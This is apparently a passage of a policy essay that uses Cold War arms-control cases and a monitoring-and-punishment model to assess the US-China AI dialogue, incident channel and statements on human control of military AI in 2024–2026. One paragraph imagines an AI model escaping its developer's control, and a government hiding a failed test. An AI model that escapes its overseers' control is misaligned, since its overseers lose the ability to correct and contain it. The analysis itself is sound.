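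The Washington Naval Treaty allowed any party to leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. Japan's naval leaders no longer accepted a smaller fleet than the American one, so the first condition for cooperation had failed. The threat of punishment had also weakened, because Congress had funded a smaller navy than the treaty allowed for most of the treaty's life.

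### Missiles and missile defences

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side only two missile defence sites, and the two countries reduced this to one in 1974. Without the treaty, each side would have had a reason to respond to the other's defences with more warheads.

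The United States and the Soviet Union each used satellites to check the other's compliance with their arms agreement, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide their own activities. They also set up a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance. In 1973 the Americans noticed new silos at Soviet missile bases and suspected a breach. The Soviets replied that the silos were for launch control. The Americans eventually concluded that this was true, and the commission had helped keep the false alarm from ending the agreement.

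In 1983, American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The radar was not yet working, so the United States could protest for years without leaving the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

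As with the cruisers, competition moved to what the agreement had left out. The Interim Agreement counted launchers, not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it had come to prefer building defences against smaller nuclear powers to keeping the limits, not because it had caught Russia in a new breach.

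### Medium-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single missile proves a breach. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, and each side kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

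The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and later dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied the charge. The United States was slow to respond, and the treaty ended when it withdrew in August 2019. By then it had another reason to leave, because China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. An agreement between two states can thus lose its value because of what a third state does.

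### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

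Late detection was only part of the problem. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States did not want to build them again. In the racing game, if a rival holds back whatever happens, a cheater earns 4 in every period instead of 3, so no discount factor makes honesty worthwhile. Moscow also had some reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped. Several Soviet scientists later recalled being told that the United States had a secret programme of its own.

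Of the four cases, the Biological Weapons Convention poses the inspection problems most like those of AI. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and thousands of ordinary laboratories have it. Talks on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001 after the United States objected that they would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without reliably catching violators.

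### How far the cases support the theory

| Agreement | Monitoring | Outcome | Condition that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Good for battleships, poor for the weight of cruisers | Held for 14 years | Japan stopped preferring restraint |
| SALT Interim Agreement and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Good, by satellite | Launcher freeze largely held, and the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years | The United States stopped preferring limits on defences |
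| INF Treaty, 1987 | Very good until 2001, then weaker | Removed a whole class of missiles, and ended in 2019 | Detection and punishment were slow, and both sides came to value the treaty less |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for about 20 years | Detection and credible punishment |

The four cases fit the theory but cannot prove it. All of them involve governments that agreed to sign, so they provide little evidence about rivals who wanted restraint but never arranged it. It is also easy to conclude after an agreement collapses that its members had stopped caring enough about the future. Nobody measured their discount factors, so the table has little on the third condition. Other causes also mattered, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end the Cold War, which probably did more for the INF Treaty than any calculation about punishment.

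The cases do offer a check on particular mechanisms. Restraint lasted longest where a breach took years to bring an advantage and the other side could see it from outside. But a secret training run might bring one within months, in a building that looks like any other data centre.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

One Cold War agreement worked without limiting either navy's weapons. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided, as the destroyer USS *Walker* did with two Soviet ships in May 1967. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at passing ships, and to give warning of dangerous exercises. Officers from both sides met every year to review incidents.

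The agreement was a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting arms, and neither navy gave up any ships. The four conditions were easy to meet because little was at stake in each encounter. A captain gained almost nothing by breaking the rules, both crews saw what happened, and the other side could reply in kind the next day. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact between the governments had stopped. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

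### The American and Chinese record, 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru. According to the White House, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The agreement was worth having, but neither side gave up much, since neither had announced any plan to let software launch a nuclear weapon. It also did not limit the use of AI to warn of an attack or to advise the person who decides whether to launch.

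The talks did not resume until after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to a new round on AI safety. Two months later they had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By then Mythos had alarmed officials in both countries.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The Chinese account was much vaguer. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua wrote one sentence about AI, reporting that the two teams had discussed it.

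Xi came to the White House four days later. The American fact sheet on the visit, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents. Xi's offer was softer in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He said that the two sides "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

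The ministry's summary left out the AI safety channel, but both governments announced it on 26 September, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

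Neither side explained in detail what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each government would have to tell the other. A model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack by criminals and a failed military test would raise very different questions. For example, a government might willingly report the escaped model but try to hide the failed test.

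### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. The meeting lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It also had to cover trade, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time for AI.

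The best-known result comes only from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account does not confirm this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control. He may have had military decisions in mind, but Xinhua did not mention them.

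| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A new dialogue, with the next exchange due by November | The two sides "can continue" their dialogue |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Announced, but absent from the summary of the presidents' talks |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

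Bessent's own wording also varied. He spoke first of "any" military decision, then of "major" military actions and operations. A rule about any military decision would apply each time a ship's automatic defences fired at a missile, while a rule about major operations would not. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it would describe an officer who approved a target after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender. Existing American policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, so Washington conceded little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

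Trump gave a different account, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents talked about AI, and both governments may count that as the exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any sharing of test methods, and neither has reported that the incident channel is working.

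Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) notes that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing could make the same objection to any limit on AI that preserved the American lead. Japan came to resent the naval ratio it accepted in 1922, which allowed it a smaller battle fleet than the United States.

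### What is planned for Miami

The presidents expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump told Fox News in early December that he was counting on Xi to come, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade seems likely to dominate, because AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, would probably be left to that meeting.

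Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced an AI agreement for the G20 summit in Miami, and the summit is unlikely to produce one. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. American officials had already cut back the agenda by July, leaving the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet, according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026).

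### Wider talks on military AI

The United States and China have become less willing to endorse the broader efforts. The main one outside the UN is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both countries endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a set of non-binding principles and China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed.

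The United States and China both take part in long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons. The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a result. In December 2023 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about such weapons, and China abstained. In 2025 the United States voted against a similar resolution. These forums have let other countries express their views but have not bound either rival to anything.

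### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan argues that the September steps are confidence-building measures, which might lower the risk of accidental escalation, rather than arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. The Shenzhen understanding belongs in the same category, even though it sounds like a limit. It has no agreed text, inspectors or penalty, and neither side could show that the other had broken it.

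Under the four conditions, there is no cooperation yet for repeated interaction to sustain, because no conduct counts as a breach that a government could punish. That is a reason not to mistake these steps for restraint, though they might still be useful in other ways.

Communication channels are most directly useful for clearing up false alarms. Under the poor monitoring described earlier, an alarm sounds in half of all periods when someone cheats and in a fifth when nobody does, and restraint requires a discount factor of 0.91. Suppose a phone call can clear up half of the false alarms, as the joint commission cleared up the one over Soviet silos. The requirement then falls to 0.77. But if a cheater can also explain away half of the true alarms, the requirement rises to 0.95, which is worse than having no channel. A channel therefore helps a future agreement most if each side can check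 what the other tells it. Even without an agreement, a call during a crisis could help by giving leaders a reason to wait.

Contact is also useful before a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should talk regularly. Officials who already know one another will find it easier to explain a strange event at short notice. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit any missiles.

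Some supporters ask for even less. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries would suffer if an AI-driven cyberattack spread through software used worldwide, so both gain from containing it early. Two navies have a similar interest in avoiding collisions, but both crews see a collision, whereas only one government may know that a model has escaped. Zhang and Du acknowledge that disclosure is difficult, because whoever discloses a failure suffers for it and may show attackers where to strike.

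Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, made a more hard-headed case for talks. Chow quotes her as saying that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI, and that cutting it off would make it harder to understand what China's vulnerabilities are, "much less how to exploit" them. The argument is sensible for an American audience, but it would also give Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say as little as possible.

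The first argument against the US-China AI dialogue is that Beijing has tended to withdraw contact when it is angry, which is when a crisis line matters most. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI dialogue also depends on the two presidents and on a Treasury secretary who negotiates tariffs, whereas the Soviet and American navies kept their meetings going partly by leaving them to naval officers.

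Critics can also argue that the talks let both governments look responsible while they race. Bessent said in the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump, quoted by Lonergan, has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of technology. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses the three-power declaration as a recycled vow that shields its signatories from accountability, and much of that criticism would also apply to the statements on AI.

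Critics who call the texts empty are largely right. By Glaser's reasoning, statements this easy to make should hardly change what either side believes about the other. The charge that the statements give cover for racing is harder to support, because there is no sign that either government would have slowed down without them. The danger would grow if officials began to treat the dialogue as a substitute for limits.

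The channel could become more useful than the statements if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident, who answers the call and how soon. Neither would have to slow down or admit an inspector. A government that then reported an embarrassing failure of its own would show good faith at some risk to itself, which neither has done so far.
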